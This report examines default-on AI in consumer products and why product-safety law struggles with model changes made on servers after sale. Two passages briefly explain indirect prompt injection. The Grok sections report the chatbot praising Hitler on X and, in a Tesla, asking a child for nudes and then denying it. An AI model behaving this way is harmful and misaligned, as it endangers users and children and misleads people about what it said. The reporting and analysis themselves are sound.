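# AI switched on by default in consumer products: how it fails, who can change it, and whether safety rules notice

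## How AI in consumer products is built, switched on and changed

Embedded AI is an AI model built into another product, such as a phone, a car, a speaker, a toy or an operating system. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The product maker sells the product, and the model provider trains the model or serves it to the product maker over the internet. Sometimes one company does both.

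Such models are now in products that people bought for other reasons. Consumer Reports' *How to Turn Off AI Tools*, a guide from the American product-testing organisation, covers Apple and Samsung phones, Google's search engine and email, Meta's social networks, and Microsoft's Windows and Word. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, says more than 600 million devices have Alexa, the company's voice assistant.

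Companies can keep changing the AI after the sale, often without physically altering the product in the customer's home. Product-safety law was developed for products like kettles and prams, which keep the form they had when they left the factory. How AI products work strongly affects whether the law's methods can detect a change in a model's behaviour when the product looks the same.

### From the microphone to the model and back

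Amazon has published a fair amount about how Alexa+, the version of its assistant introduced in February 2025, works. A program on the speaker waits for a wake word, by default "Alexa". According to the legal-information site FindLaw, the speaker then sends whatever the person says next to Amazon's servers in encrypted form. Software there turns the speech into text and assembles the input for a language model. Besides the person's words, this input normally includes a system prompt (standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour without retraining), the recent conversation, and facts the service has stored about the user, such as the favourite musicians and disliked foods that Amazon mentions.

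A routing system then tries to choose the best model for the request, drawing on Amazon's Nova family and Anthropic's Claude. The model produces either an answer or an instruction to use a tool. Most tools are APIs, fixed sets of commands that let one program operate another. Alexa+ can make several API calls in sequence, for example to book a table for lunch and then text the friend who is coming. If a business has no API, Alexa+ can use the company's website. Filters may check the request or the answer. Finally, the servers turn the text into speech and send the audio back to the speaker.

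Older voice assistants relied on explicit command patterns. All Things Distributed's *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, describes a move away from these patterns. Language models now handle the many ways people phrase a request, so outside developers no longer have to. This is more convenient, but testers no longer have a finite list of commands to work through. Amazon concedes that language models "often give different answers to the same questions" and sometimes make things up, which it did not consider good enough for controlling devices in a home. It responded by grounding the models, which means giving them reliable information to base their answers on.

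Some products do part of their AI processing on the device. A phone can store a small model, and Consumer Reports notes that switching off Apple's AI features can free a lot of storage. Requests that the model can handle may never leave the phone.

### The layers that shape an answer

The same question can bring a different answer because something changed in any of six layers.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it | What the owner sees |
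|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learned in training, which govern how it turns input into output | Model provider; also the product maker, if it trains its own version | Usually nothing, unless a company announces a new model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's words | Product maker; the provider may add its own | Normally nothing |
| Filters | Separate checks that block or replace some requests and answers | Product maker and model provider | A refusal, without the reason for it |
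| Tools and permissions | What the model can read, buy, send or operate | Product maker; outside services; the owner, by linking accounts | Linked accounts and some settings |
| Routing | The choice of model for each request | Product maker; the provider, inside its own servers | Normally nothing |
| Device software | Microphone, wake word, screen and any model on the device | Product maker | Often a version number, sometimes a notice |

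Owners can change only a small part of the system. Alexa+ lets people choose between four personality styles, from Brief to Sassy, which Amazon says change its tone but not its capabilities. Amazon groups systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions into bundles it calls "experts", so an edit to one expert can affect several rows of the table at once.

Product makers cannot always tell when a model they rely on has changed, either. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out that a provider can change a model's weights, its safety policies and the systems that serve it without changing the internet address to which customers send requests. They cite Anthropic's account of three faults in 2025, including a routing error that affected up to 16% of requests to a Claude model. A company whose product depended on that model might have noticed worse answers, but it could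 not have told whether the cause was new weights, a new policy, a server fault or the model's ordinary randomness.

### On, off and impossible to remove

A default-on feature is active unless the user or an administrator turns it off. If the company provides a way to do that, the feature is opt-out, and the person has to find the setting. Some features can't be turned off. An opt-in feature stays inactive until someone agrees to it.

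Consumer Reports found most of these arrangements in well-known products. Recent system updates turned on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of writing, summary and image features, but a single switch turns it off. Google offers no way to turn off AI Overviews, the model-written answers at the top of its search results, completely, though users can avoid them by selecting the "Web" tab. Meta's AI has no general off switch. How to remove Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, depends on the edition of Windows. Owners of the Home edition can uninstall it quickly. Owners of the Pro edition or a Copilot+ PC have to edit the operating system's configuration, which few people will attempt. Uninstalling Copilot also leaves it inside Word and Excel, where users have to disable it in each program. Companies often move such switches and its guide is undated, so the menus may have changed.

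An exit can have a price. The broadest AI setting in Gmail also takes away the spelling and grammar check.

A company can also change a default after purchase. Some owners of Amazon's Echo speakers had opted out of sending recordings by choosing a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which let the device carry out commands without first sending the audio to a server. In March 2025, Amazon told them it would remove the setting on March 28, saying its new AI features made the change necessary (Popular Science, *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*, 2025).

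Two AI features can both be on by default yet expose people to very different amounts of model output. An AI Overview appears whether or not the reader wants one, while a voice assistant mostly does nothing until somebody says its name. The number of devices sold is therefore only a rough guide to how much model output people receive.

### How a product changes after the sale

An over-the-air update sends new software to the device through a network connection. It can be detected because the version number goes up, the device may restart, and an engineer who kept an old unit can compare it with a new one. A server-side change happens on the provider's computers and installs nothing on the device, so a speaker can behave differently while its version number and contents stay the same. Providers usually rewrite a system prompt or make a filter stricter this way.

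A model swap replaces the model with another version or with another provider's model. Swapping a model that runs on the device requires an over-the-air update, while swapping one that runs on a server is a server-side change that the owner may never learn about. A model-level change is the general term for a change to the weights, instructions, filters or tools that alters the AI's behaviour without changing the hardware.

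Product makers can partly protect themselves from model changes through version pinning, which means fixing the product to one named model version until they decide to move. But this may not guarantee that the model's behaviour stays the same. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on a range of Claude models, repeating each three to five times. A database function that one model produced passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, under the same model name. They take this as a sign of an unannounced change in the provider's infrastructure, but the evidence is weak. They also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, and they used a public web page that doesn't offer pinning. More convincingly, they complain that providers seldom disclose versions and updates in enough detail for a customer to tell whether a model has changed.

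In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for robots. Providers retire and replace the models on their servers on their own schedules, and one leading family of robot models has cloud and on-device variants that are nominally the same. The model behind a stable name can therefore change "without anyone breaking a promise". Qin and colleagues know of no documented robot incident with this cause. They add that behavioural tests can reveal a substituted model only if it behaves differently on those tests.

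### Why faults and misuse spread

Unlike a chatbot's website, an AI feature that is on by default also reaches people who have not decided to use AI. Some of them will not know that a language model wrote the text they are reading, or that language models invent things. These people have less reason to check an answer and less idea of what to report when it is wrong.

Household products also affect people who are not customers. A speaker in a kitchen picks up the voices of children, guests and the cleaner, none of whom agreed to it. A child may talk to a device designed for adults and treat it as a person.

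The consequences of a model's mistake also depend on which services and devices it can control. Amazon's list for Alexa+ includes grocery orders, ride-hailing, lights and robot vacuum cleaners. In a product with tools, a mistake can lead to a purchase, a message to the wrong person or an unlocked door, rather than just a wrong sentence in a chat window. Attackers can also exploit an assistant's access to data without touching the device. In indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in material that the assistant reads, such as an email or an invitation, and the assistant then follows them.

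Many brands may rent the same hosted model, so one fault can appear in all their products on the same day. Manufacturers have long had this problem with shared components, but a car maker can trace a supplier's faulty airbags by part number. Toy companies that use the same hosted model may not know they share a supplier.

A product that depends on a remote service can lose functions its owner may have come to rely on if the connection drops or the provider shuts the service down. Amazon's decision to end local processing on the Echo increased this dependence for people who had avoided it.

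Companies can also send repairs over the same connection. A company that finds a dangerous answer can correct it on every device within hours, without asking customers to send anything back. How soon the correction arrives depends on how soon the company learns of the problem.

### An invented fleet

The following figures are made up, and serve only to show the arithmetic. A company has sold ten million devices, and each has 20 exchanges a day with its household. That makes 200 million exchanges. Suppose that one answer in a million is harmful, for example bad advice on which cleaning products are safe to mix:

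10,000,000 × 20 × 1/1,000,000 = 200 harmful answers a day

At 200 harmful answers a day, a product would give 73,000 a year. If people report one in a thousand, the maker receives a report about every five days. If a server-side change then doubles the number of harmful answers to 400 a day, the only difference the maker sees is that reports arrive about every two and a half days.

The maker could easily miss the doubling in its weekly reports. If reports arrive independently of one another, an unchanged fleet will produce three or more in about one week out of six by chance, and the average week after the doubling brings 2.8. A month is more informative, because the maker should expect six reports before the change and twelve after it, and an unchanged fleet would reach twelve in only about one month in fifty. By the end of that month, though, the change has produced some 6,000 additional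 harmful answers.

If ten brands share the model and each has a tenth of the devices, each brand goes from getting one report every fifty days to getting one every twenty-five. That change is harder to notice, and only somebody who pooled the brands' reports would have much chance of seeing it.

The example assumes that the fault is rare and that the maker waits for complaints. A change that spoiled the answer to a common question would bring complaints within a day, and a maker with a hosted model may be able to search its server records for bad answers. An outside authority has no ready access to such records, and even ten thousand test questions would probably miss a fault this rare.

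### What product-safety law takes for granted

European Union law defines several useful terms, and other legal systems use similar ones. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a hot surface or a small part that a child could swallow. Risk combines the probability that the hazard causes harm with the severity of that harm. Conformity assessment is the check, made before a product is sold, that it meets its legal requirements. Manufacturers can do this check themselves for some products. For others, they must use a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess conformity, as the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), which covers general consumer product safety, also requires manufacturers to carry out an internal risk analysis before they sell a product.

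The key legal moment for a product is when it is placed on the market, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) defines as "the first making available of a product on the Union market". The European Commission's guidance on energy-efficient products, *What does it mean 'placing a product on the Union market'?*, explains that this happens once for each unit and that the date determines which requirements the unit must meet.

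After that, national market surveillance authorities check documents and, where appropriate, test samples in laboratories. They choose what to check based on risk and take consumer complaints into account. If they find a problem, they can require corrective action. A withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching buyers, and a recall aims to get it back from people who already have it. "Defect" is mainly a term in liability law, where it means, roughly, that a product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation under rules that date from 1985. The EU updated those rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*.

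Authorities check products on a modest scale. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports checks on 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, carried 4,671 alerts in 2025. Cosmetics were the largest group, followed by toys and electrical appliances.

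Checking so few products makes sense if each one represents many others. Testing one kettle tells a laboratory about the whole batch, because the kettles are alike and will stay alike. Assessment before sale, the use of a single date to fix a unit's requirements, and recalls all rest on the same assumption. Recalls also depend on the danger being in the object. A speaker with a hosted model fits these assumptions poorly. Two units from the same box may be routed to different models, and a test one day is poor evidence of how the speaker will behave the next. Recalling the speaker removes one way of reaching the fault but leaves the fault on the server.

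Legislators have recognised part of this problem. The 2023 regulation requires a product to be safe for as long as people actually use it. The manufacturer has to consider the risks from a lost connection, from the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", and from outside items that change how it works. The last category seems broad enough to include a hosted model, although the regulation does not cover services as such. Under the preamble, a software update may change a product so much that it needs a new risk assessment. The assumption of a fixed product therefore remains more in the procedures for checking safety than in the wording of the safety duty. Ashton reports a similar finding from the Commission's 2022 evaluation of the EU's general framework for product rules. The framework concentrates on the moment of first sale, but later events, in this case repair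 and recycling, may mean that compliance should be checked again.

Governments have also begun to count harm from AI directly, whatever product it comes in. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supplies the usual definitions, which Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

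- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. In product law, a hazard is instead a source of harm, which can exist before anything has happened. A server-side change that makes a toy capable of giving dangerous advice would appear to be an AI hazard as soon as it takes effect, even if no child has yet asked a question that prompts such advice.

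Definitions like these are useful only if somebody reports the events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes reporting systems as channels through which companies, users, victims and others who know of an incident can inform the institutions that oversee AI products. The OECD's own monitor has so far relied on news reports. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that software sorts press articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and acknowledges that the result probably covers only a subset of what occurs. Of the 200 harmful answers a day in the invented fleet, the monitor would record only those reported in the press.

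## Windows, Android and Chrome: AI switched on in software people already use

Between 2023 and 2026, Microsoft and Google added language models to Windows, Android and the Chrome browser, mostly through ordinary updates. Because so many people already used their software, the companies could spread their assistants without selling new devices. Users' control over these additions varied a lot, even between two features of the same browser.

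### Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365

Microsoft (2023) announced that an early form of Copilot would arrive in a free update to Windows 11 from September 26 of that year. A version for large organisations that subscribe to Microsoft 365, the bundle that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, would follow on November 1.

About a year later, Microsoft added Copilot to the Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans without subscribers having asked for it. The change came to Australia on October 31, 2024 and to the rest of the world in January 2025, according to *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, a statement from the ACCC, Australia's competition and consumer regulator. Prices rose at the same time. Subscribers could turn Copilot off from January 2025, according to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis of the regulator's case by the law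 firm Maddocks. Turning it off did not restore the old price, and subscribers who wanted that price had to find a different plan called Classic.

Microsoft then began installing a separate program, the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, on business computers. The app puts Copilot's search, chat and other features in one place. Microsoft (2025) told administrators in a notice that the app would install automatically on Windows computers that had the Microsoft 365 programs, unless an administrator opted out. Microsoft has revised that notice five times since September 2025. It suspended the installations because of a technical fault and resumed them in mid-June 2026. Administrators see only the current version of such notices, but a separate website publicly archives the earlier ones.

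Later updates do not bring this app back after a person uninstalls it. Microsoft says in its answers to administrators' questions that the automatic installation "happens only once".

In April 2026, Microsoft introduced a policy that removes the ordinary Copilot app under narrow conditions. According to Microsoft's *New IT admin policy* (2026), the Microsoft 365 Copilot app must also be on the computer, the user must not have installed Copilot, and nobody can have launched Copilot in the last 28 days. Microsoft says it wants a single Copilot app on each device, so a computer that meets the conditions still has the Microsoft 365 Copilot app afterwards. Microsoft does not list Windows Home among the editions that support the policy, according to Windows Latest's *Windows 11 now lets you remove Microsoft Copilot app with Group Policy* (2026). Home users who want the automatic removal have to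 edit the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. They can still uninstall the app by hand, as Consumer Reports described.

### Gemini replaces Google Assistant on Android

Google went further than Microsoft and took the older product away. In March 2025, *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini* (Marquardt, 2025) announced that Google would move phone users from Google Assistant, the voice assistant it launched in 2016, to Gemini, which runs on a language model. Most phones were to lose Assistant later that year, but Google postponed this to 2026 to "deliver a seamless transition", according to 9to5Google's *Gemini will replace Google Assistant on Android in 2026* (2025).

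In early August 2026, users learned by email that the final date for Assistant was September 4, when Google would begin a removal it expected to take a few weeks. After that, nobody affected would be able to switch back. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduced the email. By September 28 the removal was widespread, according to *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026). A day later, *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini* (Simons, 2026) reported that the option to return to Assistant was missing from three different phones. Some people still have Assistant for now because their phone falls short of Gemini's minimum requirements or Google does not offer Gemini where they live (Sharma, 2026, *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant*).

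When a phone switches to Gemini, so do the watches and earbuds connected to it and any car using Android Auto, which shows the phone's apps on the dashboard screen. Cars with Google's software built in keep Assistant past the September date, so two drivers with similar dashboards may be using different assistants.

People start Gemini the way they started Assistant, by saying "Hey Google" or holding down the power button. Those who have used these words for years now get answers from a language model, and those answers can vary. People cannot keep Assistant, but Google's email describes Gemini as "the Google-provided assistant", which suggests that they may still choose another company's.

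### Two defaults in Chrome

Google first put Gemini into the Chrome browser in May 2025, for people who paid for one of its AI subscriptions. On September 18 it dropped that requirement for desktop users in the United States whose browser was set to English. They saw a new sparkle icon at the top of the window, according to Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome no longer requires a subscription*. Torres (2025), in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*, called the release the biggest upgrade in Chrome's history. Google extended Gemini in Chrome to British desktop users on July 14, 2026, as Dsilva (2026) announced in *We're expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in the U.K.* It finished the American release on Android phones that August, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini in Chrome and auto browse roll out on Android*.

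The Gemini icon appears in Chrome by default, but Google's help page *Use Gemini in Chrome* explains that people have to opt in the first time they use it. After that, each new chat shares the content of the current tab with Gemini unless they turn that off. They can share up to ten more tabs and hide the icon. They can also separately choose whether to give Gemini access to the microphone, give it their precise location, and let it browse for them. Users can pick a Gemini model from a menu, which few household products allow.

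Chrome's other AI default is Gemini Nano, a small language model that runs on the computer itself and powers writing help and scam detection. Google has offered it since 2024. In May 2026 the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome downloads the model, a file of about 4 gigabytes, without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* largely confirmed this. Its reporter found the file in a hidden folder on one Mac, deleted it, and saw it return several minutes later. The file appeared on another laptop shortly after a browser update.

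In this case the software did restore what the user had removed. Google replied that since February 2026 it had been giving users a switch in Chrome's settings that removes the model and stops further downloads. Hanff appears to have missed it. The switch works, but users have to know to use it instead of deleting the file. Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026) reports that Chrome downloads the model only if the computer has about 20 gigabytes free, so owners of small or full disks may never receive it.

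### Recall and the retreat from Copilot

Microsoft has twice backed down after complaints. The clearer case is Recall, a Windows feature that takes frequent snapshots of the screen so users can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 for Copilot+ PCs, a class of laptops designed to run AI models, and planned to turn it on by default. People objected strongly because a searchable record of everything on a screen would include private messages and bank details.

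Microsoft made Recall opt-in before any customer had it. In June 2024, its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* acknowledged "a clear signal" from customers and said Recall would be off unless people chose it during set-up. Digital Trends' *Microsoft is already backing down on its most controversial AI feature* attributed the change to the backlash. Microsoft then dropped Recall from the laptops' launch. It released a redesigned version to volunteer testers in November 2024 and to Copilot+ owners generally in April 2025, according to a timeline by the blogger Voss. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reported that the released version still required users to opt in explicitly and encrypted the snapshots. Windows Central's *You won* reports that Microsoft used the delay to address major security and privacy flaws. Public pressure therefore changed both Recall's default and how it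 worked.

The second retreat began in 2026 and is harder to interpret. On March 20, in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), the head of Windows responded to months of user feedback with a list of promises, including one to reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with the Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Windows Latest's *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026) found that Microsoft had since removed the Copilot button from the Snipping Tool and Photos. Notepad kept its AI functions under the new name "Writing Tools". The head of Xbox, Microsoft's games business, also announced that Xbox would wind down its Copilot on phones and stop developing the console version.

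Windows Latest describes all this as Microsoft giving in to angry users, and also credits competition from a cheap Apple laptop. The Xbox announcement gave a vaguer reason, that some features did not fit the direction of the business. Complaints probably mattered, since Microsoft presented the Windows changes as a response to feedback. But three months after promising those changes, it resumed automatically installing the Microsoft 365 Copilot app on business computers. Renaming a feature also reverses little, since a Notepad user who objected to Copilot may still have the same model under a label that does not mention AI.

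In both episodes, people objected to something they could see or had read about before release. A similar campaign against a new system prompt seems unlikely, since users usually wouldn't see it or read about it beforehand.

### The Australian case over Microsoft 365

The ACCC took Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary to the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that they misled about 2.7 million customers whose Personal or Family plans renewed automatically. Microsoft announced Copilot's arrival and the higher prices in two emails to those customers and a blog post. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. If all 2.7 million renewed at those prices, Microsoft would receive between A$108 million and A$135 million more a year.

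According to the ACCC, the messages gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot and pay more, or cancel. They could also choose the Classic plan, which kept their existing features at the old price without Copilot. Microsoft showed it only to people who had gone to their account page, selected "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page. The regulator alleges that Microsoft hid the plan deliberately to keep more people on the more expensive plans. It wants penalties against Microsoft and redress for customers.

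As of July 20, 2026, according to Maddocks, Microsoft had filed its defence and the court had not ruled. Microsoft accepts that neither the emails nor the original blog post mentioned the Classic plan. It argues that the plan was a temporary "retention offer" for people already leaving, and a lesser product because it would receive no further AI updates. It also points out that a support article and another blog post described the plan in January 2025. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with this defence, since Australian courts look at the overall impression a message makes on an ordinary consumer, and later articles may not correct it.

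Microsoft also argues in its defence that delivering the latest innovations as they become available "is the essence of a subscription software model", and that Copilot is a set of evolving features, not a separate product added to the bundle. On that view, subscribers have already agreed to change in general, so the company doesn't need their agreement to each particular change. The argument would apply to a model swap at least as easily as to Copilot. The court may never have to decide how far it extends, because the ACCC's complaint concerns what Microsoft told people about their choices, and a company could lose on that point and still be free to change the model.

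The ACCC learned of the problem from customers, who reported it directly and discussed it on Reddit. They had a higher bill and screenshots of the page where the cheaper plan appeared. People harmed by a change in Copilot's answers would usually have much less evidence to show a regulator.

### What businesses and households can control

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, published an unusually clear policy on defaults in July 2026. It covers GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that offers a choice of models. Administrators previously had to turn on each new model for their staff. According to GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise*, new models have been on by default since August 26. The setting was available to organisations 28 days earlier but had no effect until that date. Administrators can turn the default off with one control,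 and GitHub keeps any decision they have already made to allow or block a particular model. The default excludes some models, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and models that GitHub's data-retention agreement does not cover.

A household can get just as much notice. Google emailed users about Assistant about a month before the removals began, and in the ACCC's example, an Australian subscriber gets the first email more than three months before the renewal. But households mostly lack a control they can set during that time. Assistant users could not decline the change, and Microsoft 365 subscribers had to start cancelling to find the plan without Copilot. Americans who wanted such a plan still had to do this in June 2026, according to Windows Latest (2026).

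Google made a similar distinction with Gemini in Chrome. In *Gemini in Chrome will soon be generally available* (2025), Google told business administrators that they could set their staff's access before the feature arrived. Private users found an icon in the browser, though they still had to opt in at first use. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can block the feature through Google's Family Link service. In 2024 Google also set Chrome's generative AI features to be off by default for schools and on by default for companies that managed Chrome through Google's own service. For those companies, the features sent Google no data for improving its models.

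Microsoft does not install its Microsoft 365 Copilot app automatically for customers in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The rule depends on where the customer organisation is based, so an employee in France still gets the app automatically if the employer is American. Google's list of places where Gemini in Chrome is available contains no EU country. Neither company gives a reason on the pages that set out these limits. European law is an obvious possible reason, though for Chrome the cause could also be a slower release schedule.

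None of these controls offers version pinning. Even GitHub, which lets administrators decide which models staff may use, does not promise that a chosen model will stay the same.

### The argument over defaults

The best argument for switching AI on by default is that many people never change a setting. If a useful feature is off at the start, they will not get it, and the people who turn it on will tend to be the confident users who need it least. Microsoft makes a similar argument to administrators, saying that automatic installation helps people "easily discover" Copilot. Google also gave more people access to Gemini in Chrome when it stopped charging for it.

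The argument is stronger for security. People who never open the settings menu may well be the ones scammers hope to reach, and protection they have to find for themselves will often come too late. Torres describes how Chrome uses Gemini Nano to recognise fake technical-support pages, and reports that another feature, which detects spam-like notifications from websites, cut unwanted notifications on Android by about 3 billion a day. This is Google's own figure and it counts notifications, not frauds prevented, but it does show that a default can have a very large effect without most users doing anything. Automatic updates also let Google respond to new tricks, but a computer with the on-device model switched off doesn't receive new versions of it.

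But this doesn't justify everything Google turns on. Chrome has a single switch for on-device AI that covers both scam detection and writing help, so someone who doesn't want writing help has to give up whatever protection scam detection provides. With separate switches, Google could keep scam detection on and ask users whether they want the rest.

Critics of these defaults start with consent. They argue that people chose their browser or word processor, often years ago, and that a company can infer little from that choice about whether they want a language model in it. Asking them is evidently practical, since Microsoft does so for Recall and Google does so for Gemini in Chrome. But an agreement can come to cover much more than it did at first. Americans who opted in to Gemini in Chrome in September 2025 got an assistant that mainly answered questions about web pages. It can now carry out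 tasks on websites for them, although that ability has its own permission.

Gemini receives the current tab by default, so a person who opens Gemini while reading a medical result may share the result without meaning to. If the page is a Google document, Gemini may read the whole document through the user's account. Web pages can also contain indirect prompt injections. Dsilva says Google trains its models to recognise known attacks of this kind and has the assistant ask for confirmation before sensitive actions.

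People are also unlikely to notice when a feature they do not know about stops working properly. Microsoft's removal policy covers Copilot apps that nobody has opened in four weeks, and Chrome's model sat in a folder that most owners would never see. The problem is especially awkward for scam detection, because a user who sees no warning cannot tell whether the page is safe or the detector has become worse.

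It is harder to tell from what the companies publish how much defaults increase the use of AI. Windows Latest reports that Microsoft has more than 20 million paying business users of Copilot, a third more than a few months earlier. Employers bought those subscriptions, so the number reflects their decisions at least as much as any default. Marquardt wrote in March 2025 that millions of people had already switched from Assistant to Gemini, when the switch was still largely voluntary. A count of Gemini users today would include everyone who can no longer use Assistant. The ACCC believes that many subscribers would have taken the Classic plan had they known about it, but it is not citing a measurement. Microsoft presumably knows how many people chose Classic once they saw it, but those people had already begun to cancel and were probably keener than most to avoid the new price. GitHub can measure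 the effect better, by comparing how quickly programmers take up new models now with how quickly they did before August 26, when an administrator still had to enable each one.

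## Grok in Tesla cars: an assistant sent to vehicles already sold

In July 2025, Tesla began adding a chatbot called Grok to cars its customers already owned. Like many of the additions to Windows and Chrome, Grok arrived in an ordinary software update. But people may talk to it while they drive, and over the next year Tesla let it operate more and more of the car. The model comes from xAI, an AI company led by Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla and controls the social network X. X users can ask Grok questions publicly by typing "@grok" in a post.

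### Sixteen hours on X

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed some of the code behind Grok's account on X. The next day Grok began praising Hitler. According to Carscoops, it named him when a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with hateful posts about floods in Texas. It also attacked a supposed activist, who turned out to be fake, for having a Jewish-sounding surname. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m. on July 8, some 16 hours after the change.

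xAI apologised later that week in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. It blamed an update to a "code path" upstream of the bot, and said this was independent of the language model. The update had added a set of old instructions to the ones Grok normally received. To find the lines responsible, xAI used ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which of them cause a behaviour. It picked out three. One told Grok it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect it. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the answer engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and echo whatever views it found in the thread, including hate speech.

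If this account is right, Grok's behaviour changed drastically while its weights stayed the same, so a check of the model's version alone would not have revealed the change.

Reading the three lines in advance might not have helped much either. The first sounds provocative, but plenty of companies would be happy for a chatbot to reply like a human. The trouble came from using such instructions on X, where Grok might have to reflect the tone of a neo-Nazi's post. Testing the whole system would have been more useful. xAI says it normally tests each new model by itself and then again once it is connected to the bot. This change involved no new model, and xAI's statement leaves it unclear whether anyone ran the second set of tests on the change. To confirm the repair, xAI later simulated the threads that had triggered the failure. A regression test with similar threads would probably have caught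 the fault before release.

The explanation comes from xAI itself and may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. These instructions were separate from the older ones that xAI blamed. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed. This is compatible with most of xAI's account, since the instructions xAI blamed might have made a differently trained model merely rude.

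xAI had blamed changes of this kind before. Lawler, in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, recalls that in February 2025 it blamed an employee's change after Grok disregarded sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok inserted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into posts on unrelated topics, and xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. It then said it would publish Grok's system prompts. That helps outsiders only if they can see everything the model receives, and in July a separate piece of code was adding lines.

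The posts on X were public, so users and journalists noticed them within hours. Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok. When an assistant says something similar in a car, usually only the people inside hear it.

### Grok arrives in the car

Musk had announced by July 10 that Grok would soon come to Tesla's cars (Electrek, 2025). Tesla announced the update within a day of xAI's apology. All new Teslas delivered from July 12 had Grok, according to *Tesla's Grok AI Has Landed. Here's What We Know* (George, 2025). Older cars could get it if they had an AMD processor, which Tesla began fitting around 2021, and either Wi-Fi or a $9.99 monthly data subscription. At first Tesla offered it only in the United States.

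The failure on X is weak evidence of how Grok would behave in these cars. xAI said the fault had affected no other service that used its models, and according to Lawler, xAI was by then using different instructions for a new version, Grok 4. The failure is better evidence of how xAI managed changes, which mattered to Tesla's customers because their cars now depended on xAI's servers.

Tessie's *Version 2025.26* (2025), a page on a site that tracks Tesla software, reproduces the update's release notes, in which Tesla told owners about Grok. Tesla described an "intelligent assistant built by xAI" with personalities "ranging from Storyteller to Unhinged", and said it could not issue commands to the car. Tesla installed Grok by default, but it stayed silent until an owner opened it from the screen or held down the voice button on the steering wheel. Tesla also reserved the right to change or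 end the service at any time, as Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too* noted.

Tesla promised in the release notes that conversations would be anonymous to Tesla and not associated with the vehicle. It says on its support page that xAI processes them under xAI's own privacy notice. This protects drivers from Tesla listening in, but it also means that if a customer complains to Tesla about something Grok said, Tesla may be unable to look up the conversation.

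### The Toronto conversation

Tesla added Grok to its cars in Canada in October 2025. Farah Nasser, a former journalist in Toronto, had owned her Model 3 since 2022, years before it had a chatbot. That month, she was driving with her 12-year-old son, her 10-year-old daughter and a 10-year-old friend. Her son had already asked Grok how much sugar was in his sister's dessert and got a normal answer. He then switched to a voice called "Gork" and started discussing whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better footballer. According to Nasser, Grok then asked him, "Why don't you send me some nudes?"

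Nobody recorded the exchange, but Nasser then parked, sent the children indoors and filmed herself questioning Grok. Daily Hive's *Canadian journalist calls out Grok AI chatbot for NSFW request* describes the video. She asked Grok what it had asked her to send, and it replied, "A nude, probably." When she asked why, it made another sexual remark. When she told it that it had been talking to a ten-year-old, it denied making the request, then joked that it might have meant a newt.

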